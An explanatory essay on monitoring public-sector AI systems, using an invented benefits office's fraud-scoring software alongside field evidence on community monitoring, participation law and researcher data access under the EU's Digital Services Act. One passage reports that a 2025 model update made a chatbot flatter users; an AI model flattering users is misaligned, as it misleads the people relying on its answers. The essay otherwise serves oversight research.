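Affected people have a stake in the result. A claimant who hid income benefits if the city scraps the software, and an honest one who lost a month's rent may see a fault in every stopped payment. But experts and officials have stakes too. A consultancy wants its contract renewed, an embedded evaluator wants to be let in again, and employees have careers to think about. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who develop AI systems. Seven said that what outsiders tell them can conflict with their managers' or colleagues' beliefs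 about the product, and one described pressure to get the answers that management wanted.

Everyone has a stake, and any stake can bias a monitor, so monitors should be chosen with the direction of their bias in mind. Claimants will tend to raise too many alarms and the benefits office too few, so each is a useful check on the other. The union could choose the question and the test before it sees any data, and a statistician it doesn't employ could do the counting. A member with an open fraud case should stay out of decisions about that case.

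Capture by an organised faction is harder to prevent. The union recruits among shift workers, so its monitoring may serve them well and neglect single parents who never come to meetings. Ostrom reports the same problem in villages, where a local elite that makes the rules tends to take most of the benefits. Rotation helps, and so would drawing some of the monitors by lot from all 40,000 claimants. Mansbridge concludes from her study of New England town meetings that a random sample of citizens would make a plausible, though not ideal, assembly. But a lottery produces beginners, who may depend on whoever provides their staff and briefing papers. Keeping some members for several years would reduce that dependence but give a faction more time to form.

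Even without a faction, members of a group disagree, as the teachers in Hawai'i did about the pineapple problem. In a more serious example from Mansbridge, the Illinois Commission on the Status of Women had 16 members, one of them a Black woman, when it debated a law that made men accused of rape prove that the woman had consented. Lynching and racist policing gave Black women particular reasons to worry about such a law, and Mansbridge could not establish whether the commission had discussed them. She recommends giving a group several seats, so that its members can disagree openly and none of them has to speak for the whole group. Handing the decision to outside experts would not remove the disagreement, because the experts would still be taking a side, perhaps without realising that the group was divided.

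Few claimants or city councillors could examine a scoring model themselves. Councillors hire people who can, and the residents of Woburn found two biostatisticians at Harvard. The more serious problem is that people who hire experts come to depend on them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens' bodies need to hear competing experts, because a single set of experts could capture the process. Hearing competing experts is expensive, so this objection applies most to groups that can't afford even one.

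The last objection is that monitoring burdens people whom the system has already harmed. A shift worker who is behind with her rent has more urgent things to do with her evenings. Low pay also affects who comes forward. In 1972 New Hampshire paid its state legislators $200 a year and had more women legislators than any other state. Many were older homemakers with little wish for a political career, and Mansbridge reports that most of the women did not see themselves as acting for women. An unpaid panel of claimants would probably attract those with time to spare, who may be the ones in least trouble. The obvious reply is to pay the monitors from a fund that the benefits office doesn't control. The inspectorate would still need to take complaints from everyone else, because nobody should have to join a panel to be heard.

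### When does taking part bring power?

A group can take part in monitoring for years without deciding anything. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (November 2026) examine how this happens in tests of AI models in Africa. The participants are mostly researchers and national institutes, so they represent people harmed by AI only loosely, by sharing their region and languages. But they are in a similar position to any group that contributes knowledge to a test someone else runs.

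The study's framework, PAAI, has four parts:

- Power divides into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, what to test and how to score it, or, at a lower level, contributing tasks and data to a framework that others have set. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models.
- Access is about the terms of use, such as how long they last and whether the evaluators run the models themselves.
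- Adequacy is about whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is about whether the evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and carry on, without needing anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues started with more than 200 sources, looked closely at 47 and kept 12 projects dated between November 2022 and December 2025. Three researchers independently classified each project, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

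| Group | Who held authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design | Two joint tests by national AI institutes; a Georgia Tech and Google Research study of medical models; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in one joint test, minimal in the other; not assessed for the two medical studies |
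| Dependent innovation | Africans led the design but did not control the infrastructure | Three language benchmarks (Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench); a critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Partial for the benchmarks; the other two ran no models and were independent only as analysis |
| Constrained independence | Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the infrastructure | Lelapa AI's language model; Sunbird AI's speech recognition; SAfriSenti, on sentiment in tweets | Partial for Lelapa AI; high for the other two |

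In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten of their clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting images. All the analysis took place in Spain. It needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware can't explain the division of work. The African researchers behind Uhura had far more say, since they designed the test. But they could use the models only through the companies' online services. OpenAI, which employed several of the co-authors, provided free credits and could have ended its part of the access at any time.

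Control over design alone never brought more than partial independence. Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, which controlled both the design and the infrastructure, reached a high level of independence, and both still had tight limits. Sunbird AI relied on a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti could label only as many tweets as its volunteers had time for.

Adan and colleagues caution that this link is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. With so few cases, they also call it a documented pattern rather than a statistical result. The link also depends on how they classify resources. They treat a foundation's grant as the evaluators' own resource while it lasts, but not a company's credits, even though a foundation can also decline to renew.

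Sunbird AI trained the speech models it tested, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. The bigger limitation for monitoring is that neither was checking a powerful company's closed system. Even a group that owned all its computers would need the company's permission to look inside such a system, so high independence would be harder to reach than these two cases suggest.

To find out whether the pattern is just a result of poverty, Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by an international network of national AI institutes, most of them from rich countries. They recorded the roles each of the ten member institutes played, 29 in all. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

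Kenya was the network's only African member. In the February 2025 test of ten languages, its staff checked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July the institutes tested AI agents, and Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the test's design, only Kenya's has no record of running a model. The resulting papers credit Kenyan staff as co-authors, but there is no record of Kenya having a right to repeat the test or keep using the tools.

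The documents don't record Canada running models in any of the tests either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. They don't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role, and the lead institutes, which wrote the report, may have left out some of what others did.

The division of work may have made the test less accurate. In the July test, the software that scored the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. The disagreement was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring. Still, a larger role for Kenya might not have prevented the errors. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring. A panel of claimants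 that wrote good questions, but relied on the benefits office to calculate the results, would be in much the same position as Kenya.

### From consultation to control

Laws in Europe and the United States give affected people several kinds of role, most of them weak (Kaminski and Malgieri, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, 2025). Campaigners have proposed stronger ones. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, ECNL objected in *How can the EU include stakeholders to ensure effective implementation* (2022) that governments and the European Commission would be evaluating their own work, and proposed an advisory group including representatives of affected groups. In *Oversight*, Privacy International proposes a "civilian control board" for technologies that a public authority runs with a private company and that are likely to harm some communities more than others.

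| Form | Example | What affected people would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Optional involvement | California's draft rules of November 2024, under which a business "may" include consumers or their advocates in a risk assessment | Nothing, unless the business invites them |
| Required consultation | Impact assessments under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law | What to say, but not what happens next |
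| Advisory seats | Colorado's task force on facial recognition; ECNL's proposed group | Part of the advice |
| Civilian control board | Privacy International's proposal | Which complaints to take up, and whether to give consent when the board asks for it |
| Veto | Proposals for community control of algorithms in criminal justice | Whether the system goes ahead |
| Full control | Community-led monitoring | The questions, the data collection and the use of the findings |

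When involving the people at risk is optional, few firms seem to do it. Kallina and colleagues also surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Of these, 32% said that their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people in developing it. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%, so at most about one in seven of the respondents whose systems affected the public had involved it. Expecting a group to be affected made no significant difference to whether developers involved it. By contrast, 58% had involved users, presumably because a firm needs them to like the product.

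The survey is a rough guide, since the researchers recruited through their own networks and a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. Its questions were also about developing AI systems, and firms might behave differently when monitoring a system in use. But judging by the interviews, they seem unlikely to do better. Eight of the ten practitioners said that commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from outsiders. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that management cared only about possible bad press.

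Required consultation would fix some of this, but the requirements tend to be vague. Kaminski and Malgieri trace the vagueness to the two very different movements that support them. Advocates of racial justice want communities to have power over the systems that affect them, including the power to refuse them. Risk managers want to hear about problems so that the organisation can handle them. Both can agree on a law that mentions "stakeholders", and they can agree more easily if the law doesn't specify what happens when the stakeholders object.

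The civilian control board goes further, because its members would be people directly affected by the technology and it would work for as long as the technology was in use. The authorities would consult it before using the technology, and it would seek the affected population's consent and voice their complaints. But Privacy International gives a separate, independent oversight body the power to approve or reject new uses, so the board has no explicit veto. Its influence would depend on whether that body treated a refusal of consent as final.

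Kaminski and Malgieri cite the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who calls for communities to have a real veto over algorithms in criminal justice. A veto would make officials listen, but Mansbridge objects that group vetoes favour the status quo and that someone must decide which groups deserve one. In the invented city, claimants with a veto over software updates could have blocked the update that singled out shift workers, if they had known what it would do. Another group could later have blocked the repair. A power to suspend the software for a month, until the office answered a warning in public, would avoid most of that problem. Kaminski and Malgieri themselves favour a right for groups to contest a system already in use, with real consequences for its design or continued use. That fits monitoring better than a veto before launch, because many faults appear only later.

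Full control would put the union in charge of the questions, the analysis and the warnings. The union would also need its own analysts, computers and secure funding to meet the standard of Adan and colleagues. Even with these, it could still depend on the benefits office for the fraud scores, unless the law gave it a right to see them.

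## What happened when affected people did the monitoring?

Nobody has yet put affected people in charge of monitoring some AI systems, left others as they were, and compared the results. Researchers have run controlled trials of local people monitoring clinics, roads, forests and wells. In most of these trials, outsiders designed the monitoring and local people took part in it, so the trials test something weaker than the full authority a claimants' union might want.

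### Clinics in Uganda

The most influential trial began in Uganda in 2004 and covered 50 rural public clinics (Björkman and Svensson 2009, *Power to the People*). In the villages served by half of the clinics, local organisations held two rounds of meetings to engage residents with the state of their clinic and help them hold its staff to account. A year later, these residents were monitoring their clinics more closely and the staff appeared to be working harder. Deaths of children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison areas.

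Ten years after that trial began, another team tried to repeat it as closely as possible, with nearly four times as many clinics. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, worked with 187 health centres in 16 districts and chose at random which of them would get the programme. It had three steps:

1. The researchers surveyed local households and gave both residents and clinic staff a report card on the clinic, with district averages for comparison.
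2. Residents and staff met separately to discuss the card and write a plan. About 100 residents came to the average meeting.
3. The two groups then met and agreed on a "social contract" that listed what each would do. Organisers returned every six months to check on progress.

The researchers followed 7,288 households. Twenty months after the programme started, children in the areas that had it were no less likely to die than children elsewhere, and families there didn't use the clinics any more often. Residents didn't monitor the staff more closely. If anything, fewer of them thought the community would find out if a health worker made no effort. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small benefits on most of these measures.

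Care improved slightly. Clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs, and their patients were 2.3 points more likely to say that someone had clearly explained the diagnosis. Since residents had not applied more pressure, Raffler and colleagues think the staff reacted directly to the report cards and meetings, perhaps because they felt watched.

Why did the first trial do so much better? The later programme reached few people, and fewer than 20% of households in its villages had heard of the meetings. But the first trial's meetings drew about 150 people from areas with 2,500 households, so its direct reach was small too. Raffler and colleagues put more weight on how bad things were at the start. Child mortality in Uganda halved between the two trials, and a clinic can save more lives where many sick children never see a nurse. They compared six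 similar trials:

| Trial and starting year | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | More pressure from residents? | More use of clinics? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
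| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |

(The Indian result is unclear because Raffler and colleagues describe it as an effect in one place and as no effect in another.)

The table fits their explanation, and so does a result from their own trial, in which the programme did reduce child deaths around the clinics that started with the highest mortality. But the six trials, in five countries, also differ in many ways besides child mortality. Chance is another possible explanation, since a trial of 50 clinics can easily overstate an effect.

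Five trials measured how much pressure residents put on staff, and it increased in only one. Where children's lives were saved, more families had also started using the clinics. Increased use has no obvious equivalent as a benefit of monitoring AI. For example, people claiming benefits can't improve their fraud scores by visiting the benefits office more often.

### Roads in Indonesia

Uganda's trials compared community monitoring with no new monitoring. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared it with government audits. In 608 villages on Java, local teams were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically using about $8,800 of public money. A dishonest team could inflate its bills or charge for work that villagers had done for free. To measure the theft, engineers later dug samples out of each road, estimated what the materials and wages had actually cost,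 and compared the total with the village's accounts. On average, 24% of the money was missing.

Olken chose some villages at random and told them that government auditors would definitely come, when the usual chance was about 4%. He also tried to raise attendance at the three meetings where each team had to account for its spending. Normally, 30 to 50 of a village's roughly 2,500 adults came, most of them from the local elite. In about a third of the villages, the researchers sent hundreds of invitations. In another third, they added an anonymous comment form to the invitations and summarised the answers at the meeting.

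The audits reduced missing money by about 8 percentage points. The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, nearly all of them ordinary villagers. But neither version of the invitations reduced missing money by more than about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Villagers did protect their own wages, though. The invitations alone reduced missing labour money by 14 to 22 points and had no effect on missing money for materials. Since labour was only about 20% of the cost, even a 20-point fall in missing wages saves just 4% of the total (0.2 × 0.2). Villagers did have information about materials, since their suspicions of corruption matched the overpricing of materials better than the missing wages. Olken's explanation is that a worker who recovers stolen wages can keep them, while a better road benefits everyone, so each person can leave the effort to others.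 By the same reasoning, shift workers in the invented city would push hard for their own late payments, but few would come to a meeting about the software's error rate.

The comment forms also reduced missing money, but only when schools distributed them. The reduction was roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, about as much as with an audit. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, missing money did not fall, and the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would approve of the project. Olken chose the method of distribution at random, so this is good evidence of capture, although the reduction with school distribution is statistically significant in only some versions of his analysis.

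Even in audited villages, almost 20% of the money was still missing. The auditors found a problem in 90% of these villages, but mostly missing receipts and ignored procedures, which prove nothing in court. Relatives of the project head were also 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road if the village faced an audit. Olken thinks hiring relatives may have been a substitute for theft, since the auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. A company or agency that runs an AI system could likewise respond to monitoring by improving only what the monitor measures.

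### Do people stop watching when an auditor comes?

Some of Olken's villages had both an audit and extra participation. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2025), in *Monitoring Corruption*, went back to his data and found that participation reduced missing money by over 90% less in villages that also had an audit. An earlier version of their paper, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), includes the averages for villages where schools distributed the invitations, with or without comment forms:

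| Average share of the money missing | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Participation alone did almost as well as an audit alone, and combining them did no better than an audit alone. People in audited villages were less likely to attend the meetings, speak at them or raise problems. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that villagers saw little point in taking part when auditors were coming anyway, and estimate that participation alone was almost three times as cost-effective as an audit alone.

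This is a problem for proposals to have a national inspectorate support a claimants' union. Two operators together should reveal more harms than either would alone, but only if neither reduces its effort because the other is also monitoring, as the residents of these villages seem to have done.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Gonzalez and colleagues analyzed the trial long after it ended and had to divide the villages into small groups. Only about a hundred villages had invitations through schools and no audit. The auditors also did not need the villagers, because they inspected every road regardless of what anyone said at meetings. If an inspectorate needed claimants' reports to decide which cases to open, claimants would have more reason to keep watching.

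### Wells and forests in six countries

The villages in the previous section had developed their own ways to monitor a forest or an irrigation canal. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outsiders can introduce such monitoring where it doesn't exist. The researchers ran coordinated trials in six countries, where they encouraged 400 communities to start monitoring and left 347 alone.

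According to UMBC, a university in Maryland, monitors in dry parts of Brazil used a sensor to measure the water level in wells. In Peru, monitors received monthly deforestation alerts, based on satellite data, through a smartphone app. Other communities monitored forests in Liberia and Uganda and surface water in Chinese cities.

Most of the 400 communities monitored regularly for a year. On average across the six countries, they used less of the shared resource than the communities left alone, knew more about it, and were more satisfied with how things were going. The effects were modest, but the result is encouraging because it comes from many communities in very different places.

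The results were probably better than in Uganda's clinics partly because the people who received the information could often act on it themselves. Villagers who learn that their well is running low can draw less water. But patients who learn that their clinic has run out of drugs have to persuade someone else to order more, and claimants who learn that the fraud software is unfair have to persuade someone else to change it.

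### South Africa's clinic monitors

In all these trials the researchers decided what to measure. A South African programme called Ritshidze, which means "saving our lives" in Tshivenda, is much closer to community-led monitoring. The Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), an organisation of people living with HIV and their supporters, leads it with two American groups, Health GAP and amfAR (Rambau, 2025, *Lessons from South Africa*). TAC's members knew from experience about long queues, missing medicines and rude staff, and wanted evidence that officials could not dismiss.

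Spotlight's *World’s biggest community-led health watchdog falters as US backs out* (2025) describes how the Ritshidze programme worked before it lost its funding. Ritshidze trained community members to collect data on nearly 500 indicators. Every three months they visited more than 450 clinics, where they talked to patients, observed the service and questioned managers. They then took the results back to each clinic with proposed solutions. After 4,794 such meetings, clinic staff had made 3,509 sets of commitments. If a clinic did not respond or could not fix a problem, Ritshidze raised it with district, provincial or national government. It also published all its data.

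The average wait at these clinics fell from nearly six hours in 2020 to just over three in 2024. The share of people who received three months of HIV medicine at a time, which saves them trips to the clinic, rose from 18% to 60%. In Thabo Mofutsanyana district, where Ritshidze campaigned for these longer supplies, the share rose from 11% to 88% between April and the end of 2024.

Spotlight, which TAC used to co-publish, acknowledges that it is hard to separate Ritshidze's effect from other causes. The first year of the covid pandemic is an odd starting point for comparing waiting times, and updated national guidelines had recommended longer supplies since 2023. The district campaign is better evidence, because the rise came quickly and followed a specific effort. But the figures come from TAC's general secretary, Anele Yawa, who understandably chose a successful example.

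Research on Ritshidze doesn't show what would have happened without the programme. *Evaluation of Ritshidze community‐led monitoring programme in South Africa* (Yawa, Rambau and colleagues, 2022), the programme's own evaluation, compared its first year with its second. *Outcomes from a community‐led monitoring (CLM) intervention in Malawi and South Africa* (Oberth, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that funders have put more than $100 million into community-led monitoring since 2020, yet few studies show that it changes people's health or their use of services.

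Ritshidze depended largely on American aid, which reached it through UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme. UNAIDS (2025) reported in February that the halt in US support had paused the monitoring. Ritshidze laid off more than a hundred people and kept only a quarter of its community monitors, according to allAfrica's *Who Will Watch the Clinics Now?* (2025).

The remaining staff managed one more round between April and June 2025, in six provinces. They surveyed 32,530 patients and found that 9% fewer people were getting a three-month supply than in January. About 12% of clinics reported having fewer staff, or none, to carry out viral load tests, which show whether HIV treatment is working. Yawa said there was no lasting funding for further rounds and that the meetings where communities held officials to account had stopped.

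The same government had been paying for many of the HIV services and for the people who checked them, so both lost funding at once. The monitors were losing their jobs just when patients most needed an early warning. Think Global Health's *United States Pulls Funding for South Africa, Threatening HIV Defenses* reports that the US State Department went further on 18 June 2026, announcing that it would permanently end all its HIV aid to South Africa by early 2027.

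A community that monitors an AI system could face the same risk if its money comes from the company or agency it watches. For example, the benefits office might cut the union's grant in the same budget that cuts the caseworkers who correct the software's mistakes.

### Workers and residents who investigated algorithms

People who monitor an AI system have a harder job than Ritshidze's monitors, who could walk into a clinic and count the people in the queue. In 2020, the American delivery company Shipt replaced a simple pay formula with an algorithm it did not fully explain, and some workers suspected a pay cut. One of them, Willy Solis, worked with Dana Calacci, then a researcher at MIT, on a calculator to check. Workers texted in screenshots of their pay for an order, and the software compared it with what the old formula would have paid. The pooled results showed that many workers were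 earning less while others were earning more, which the company's average pay alone would not have shown.

The workers volunteered, and those who felt underpaid probably had more reason to join, so their results could not show what share of all Shipt workers had lost money. Each worker could still use the calculator to identify a loss without any data from the company, because everyone knew the old pay formula. Claimants in the invented city have no such formula for their fraud scores. The calculator also gave workers no power to make Shipt change its pay.

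*Community-led AI Audits*, by the Spanish organisation Eticas Foundation, sets out a more general four-step method for investigating algorithms with the people they affect. Community members first identify a system that worries them. Auditors then interview people, study the technology and the law, and work out who is responsible for the system. Next, both groups collect evidence, for example from volunteers' own records, experiments or public data. Finally, they analyse it and use the results in campaigns, policy proposals or lawsuits.

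Eticas has examined RisCanvi, the software that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and ride-hailing apps in Spain. The two are very different to investigate. To test whether an app serves Roma neighbourhoods as well as others, volunteers can request rides from several places at the same times and count how often no car is available. Anyone can repeat the test without the company's permission. Residents are left without a car whether the algorithm or the drivers avoided the neighbourhood, but the test can't show which was responsible.

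Prisoners can't request a second risk score from a different address to test the software. Interviews can show that prisoners don't understand their scores or can't challenge them, and public statistics can show differences between groups. But an auditor needs individual records to establish that the software treats similar prisoners differently, and only the prison authorities can provide them.

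Eticas argues that its method gives a more complete picture of an algorithm's effects than a traditional audit. This is plausible for choosing which system to audit and for finding harms that nobody records. Testing the claim would require giving the same system to both kinds of auditor and comparing their findings.

### Standing bodies in Oakland and Amsterdam

Monitoring has to continue after the point where an audit would publish its report and end. Oakland, California, has had a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission since 2016, after residents fought a plan for a citywide surveillance centre. The mayor and city councillors appoint residents as its members. Under a 2018 ordinance, any department, including the police, that wants to use surveillance technology must first give the commission a proposed policy and an assessment of the effects. The city council then votes, and the department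 must report every year on how it uses the technology.

The commission only advises, and it relies on what departments tell it. Its members don't have to come from the neighbourhoods that the police watch most, so it represents residents in general better than those at greatest risk. But the ordinance forces officials to respond even if the commission loses interest, because a department needs a public vote before it starts and has to produce a report each year afterwards.

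Amsterdam's Participation Council had no comparable power over the city, which ran its Smart Check pilot despite the council's objections. The city later dropped the model because of the pilot's results, not because the council had opposed it.

### Information, authority, money and protection

People often explain these successes and failures by four conditions: whether people got information they had lacked, whether they could speak without fear of reprisal, whether an authority had to respond, and whether the funding lasted. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

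The large Ugandan trial is strong evidence that information alone is not enough. Villagers got report cards, meetings and a written agreement, but no means to penalise a bad health worker. They also couldn't tell whether a clinic performed badly because its staff were lazy or because the government had sent no drugs. Claimants could face a similar problem if the benefits office blamed the software company. Information may help more when it shows people that others share their complaint. In Indonesia, the comment forms made villagers no more likely to discuss corruption than invitations alone did. But the forms raised the chance that a meeting would take serious action, such as demanding money back, by 1.5 percentage points. Because such action was rare, this was an increase of about 70%. Olken suspects that villagers are readier to side with whoever speaks up when they know that many others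 agree.

An outside authority can reduce wrongdoing, as Olken's audits and the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat did. It is much less certain that an authority makes *community* monitoring work better. In the large Ugandan trial, the programme improved care nearly twice as much where local government officials came to the meetings. Unlike residents, the officials could discipline health workers. But they chose which meetings to attend, and may have picked places that were going to improve anyway. The Indonesian reanalysis is evidence against a benefit from involving an authority. None of these trials tested the arrangement that would suit claimants best, in which an authority must investigate what the community finds and publish a reply.

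Ritshidze provides strong evidence that monitoring shrinks when its funding stops. The harm to patients is harder to measure because the clinics lost funding at the same time. It is also unclear how long a community has to monitor before the benefits appear. Björkman and Svensson found benefits within a year, but Raffler and colleagues found few after twenty months.

The evidence is weakest for protection from reprisal. Invitations sent through schools did not measurably reduce theft, but invitations with an anonymous form did, which suggests that anonymity helped. However, the form also told villagers how many others agreed with them, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The evidence is stronger that it matters who hands out the forms. If the claimants' union wants to know how the fraud software treats people, it should not let the benefits office choose who receives the questionnaire.

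## How do monitors get the data?

The claimants' union can survey its members about what happened to them, but the fraud scores are on the benefits office's computers. Every operator except the monitored party has this problem. The depth of an operator's access to the system determines what it can learn, and how long it can keep monitoring depends on who can cut off that access.

### Outputs, records and internals

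An operator with access only to a system's outputs can give it inputs and see what it returns. Suppose a university team can submit made-up claims to the invented city's software. The team writes 100 pairs of claims that are identical except that one claimant earns the same wage every week and the other earns the same total in irregular amounts. If the irregular earner gets the higher score in nearly every pair, irregular wages raise the score. If the team can also run the version from before the March update, it can check whether the update caused this effect.

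But the team can't tell how many people this harms. The office investigates the 200 highest scores among 40,000, so whether a score of 71 leads to an investigation depends on what everybody else scored that month. For that, an operator needs records of real use. Suppose 4,000 of the claimants work shifts, and the records look like this:

| Invented figures for one month | Shift workers (4,000) | Everyone else (36,000) |
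|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the update | 20 (0.5%) | 180 (0.5%) |
| Investigated after the update | 60 (1.5%) | 140 (0.39%) |
| Investigated after the update despite having done nothing wrong | 54 (1.35%) | 98 (0.27%) |

After the update, a shift worker is five times as likely as another claimant to face a wrongful investigation. The office's monthly total doesn't reveal this, because it was 200 both before and after. The office's records also can't show how much fraud the software misses, because the office learns the truth only about people it investigates. Nor can the records establish that the software caused the change, since something else may have changed in March. The paired claims are better evidence of the cause.

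To find out why the fault arose and who knew about it, an operator needs access to the system's internals (its code, weights and training data), the documents about it, and the staff. The supplier's notes might show that its engineers copied the rule on irregular wages from another city. An email from April might show that an analyst reported the problem and got no reply. In a simple scoring model, an inspector can look up how much weight irregular wages carry. A chatbot has billions of unlabelled weights, so an inspector would have to experiment on a copy of the model.

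These kinds of evidence conflicted when OpenAI tested its April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users. OpenAI later said that users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. An outsider who saw only the trial records would probably have approved the update, while one who could talk to the testers might have asked for a delay.

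### Four ways in

An operator can ask the company or agency for permission, rely on a law that requires data sharing, pool individuals' rights to their own records, or collect what it can without asking.

| Route | Who decides | What the monitor usually sees | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The monitored party | Whatever it offers, from public posts to internal systems | The monitored party, within the terms of any contract |
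| Legal duty | A regulator, or a court in a dispute | The data that the law covers | The regulator, a court or the legislature |
| Pooled individual rights | Each person who asks, and a court if the company refuses | Records about those people | Each person for her own records; the legislature for everybody |
| Collection without permission | The monitor and its volunteers | What appears on users' screens | The company, by blocking accounts or changing its site; sometimes a court |

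### Access by permission

Academic researchers used to collect posts from Twitter, now X, through a free research API, an interface that lets a program request data. The company withdrew it in 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Such closures hurt monitoring more than they hurt a single study. A finished study keeps its results, but a monitor has to keep repeating the same measurement, and a company can end the series just before the change it most needs to measure. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to default time limits and other protections for American teenagers, in a settlement that still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou asks who outside the company will be able to tell whether such measures work.

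AI companies also grant access voluntarily. OpenAI gave free credits to the African researchers behind Uhura, and Anthropic gave desks to METR's staff. This route can give outsiders deeper access than any other, and it can be quick. METR's team started work about a month after Anthropic's promise. But outsiders still rely on the company to hand over the right data, which Facebook once failed to do for a group of researchers.

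### What Article 40 requires

For the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Digital Services Act replaces permission with a duty. Article 40, whose text Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces, has one procedure for data that only the company can see and another for data that is public on its site. Researchers who want non-public data go through five steps:

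1. They apply through an online portal. They must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and show that they need it. They must use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them, and publish the results free of charge.
2. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides. It has to be the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Researchers may apply to the coordinator in their own country instead, but that office only gives an opinion and passes the application on.
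3. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the platform a formal request on the researchers' behalf or tells them why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can do so on two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator rules on the proposal within another 15 days.
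5. The researchers receive the data or work on it in a secure environment. The coordinator can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions, but must hear them first.

The systemic risks include illegal content, discrimination, and harm to elections, children or mental well-being. The main difference from permission is in the fourth step, where a platform cannot avoid sharing data just by claiming trade secrets. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that commercial considerations should change how researchers get access, for example by adding security requirements, and should not lead to an automatic refusal. The platform can ask for mediation, but the coordinator still decides.

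The procedure is too slow for most early warnings. Eighty working days are 16 weeks, and a dispute over changes can add as many as 30 days, so researchers could wait nearly five months before the platform has to start sharing data. If the law covered the invented city's software, a team that applied on 1 April, soon after the update, might see the first records in late August.

The rules also favour outside experts over the people at risk. A claimants' union or a newspaper is not normally a research organisation, so it would need a university to apply for the data and take responsibility for it. The university would choose the final wording of the question.

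Public data is easier to request, at least in principle. Under paragraph 12 of the same article, researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, can ask the platform directly. They must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and need. The platform must then give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

### The first year of requests

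Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at two Dutch universities, were on one of the first teams to apply for non-public data, on the portal's opening day in October 2025. They wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested data such as the posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. In February 2026 the Irish coordinator rejected the request, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*).

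Some of the reasons were substantive, since the coordinator found that the team had not justified the data and the period it asked for. Others were formal. The team's members worked full-time at universities, but they failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi had treated the application like one for a research grant. They now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, but few charities have such staff.

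By 19 May 2026, the national coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September that the coordinators had approved none. But less than two weeks before her talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. Even if Weller had missed a case, the route had produced very little in almost a year. Most platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so one national office must handle most of the applications.

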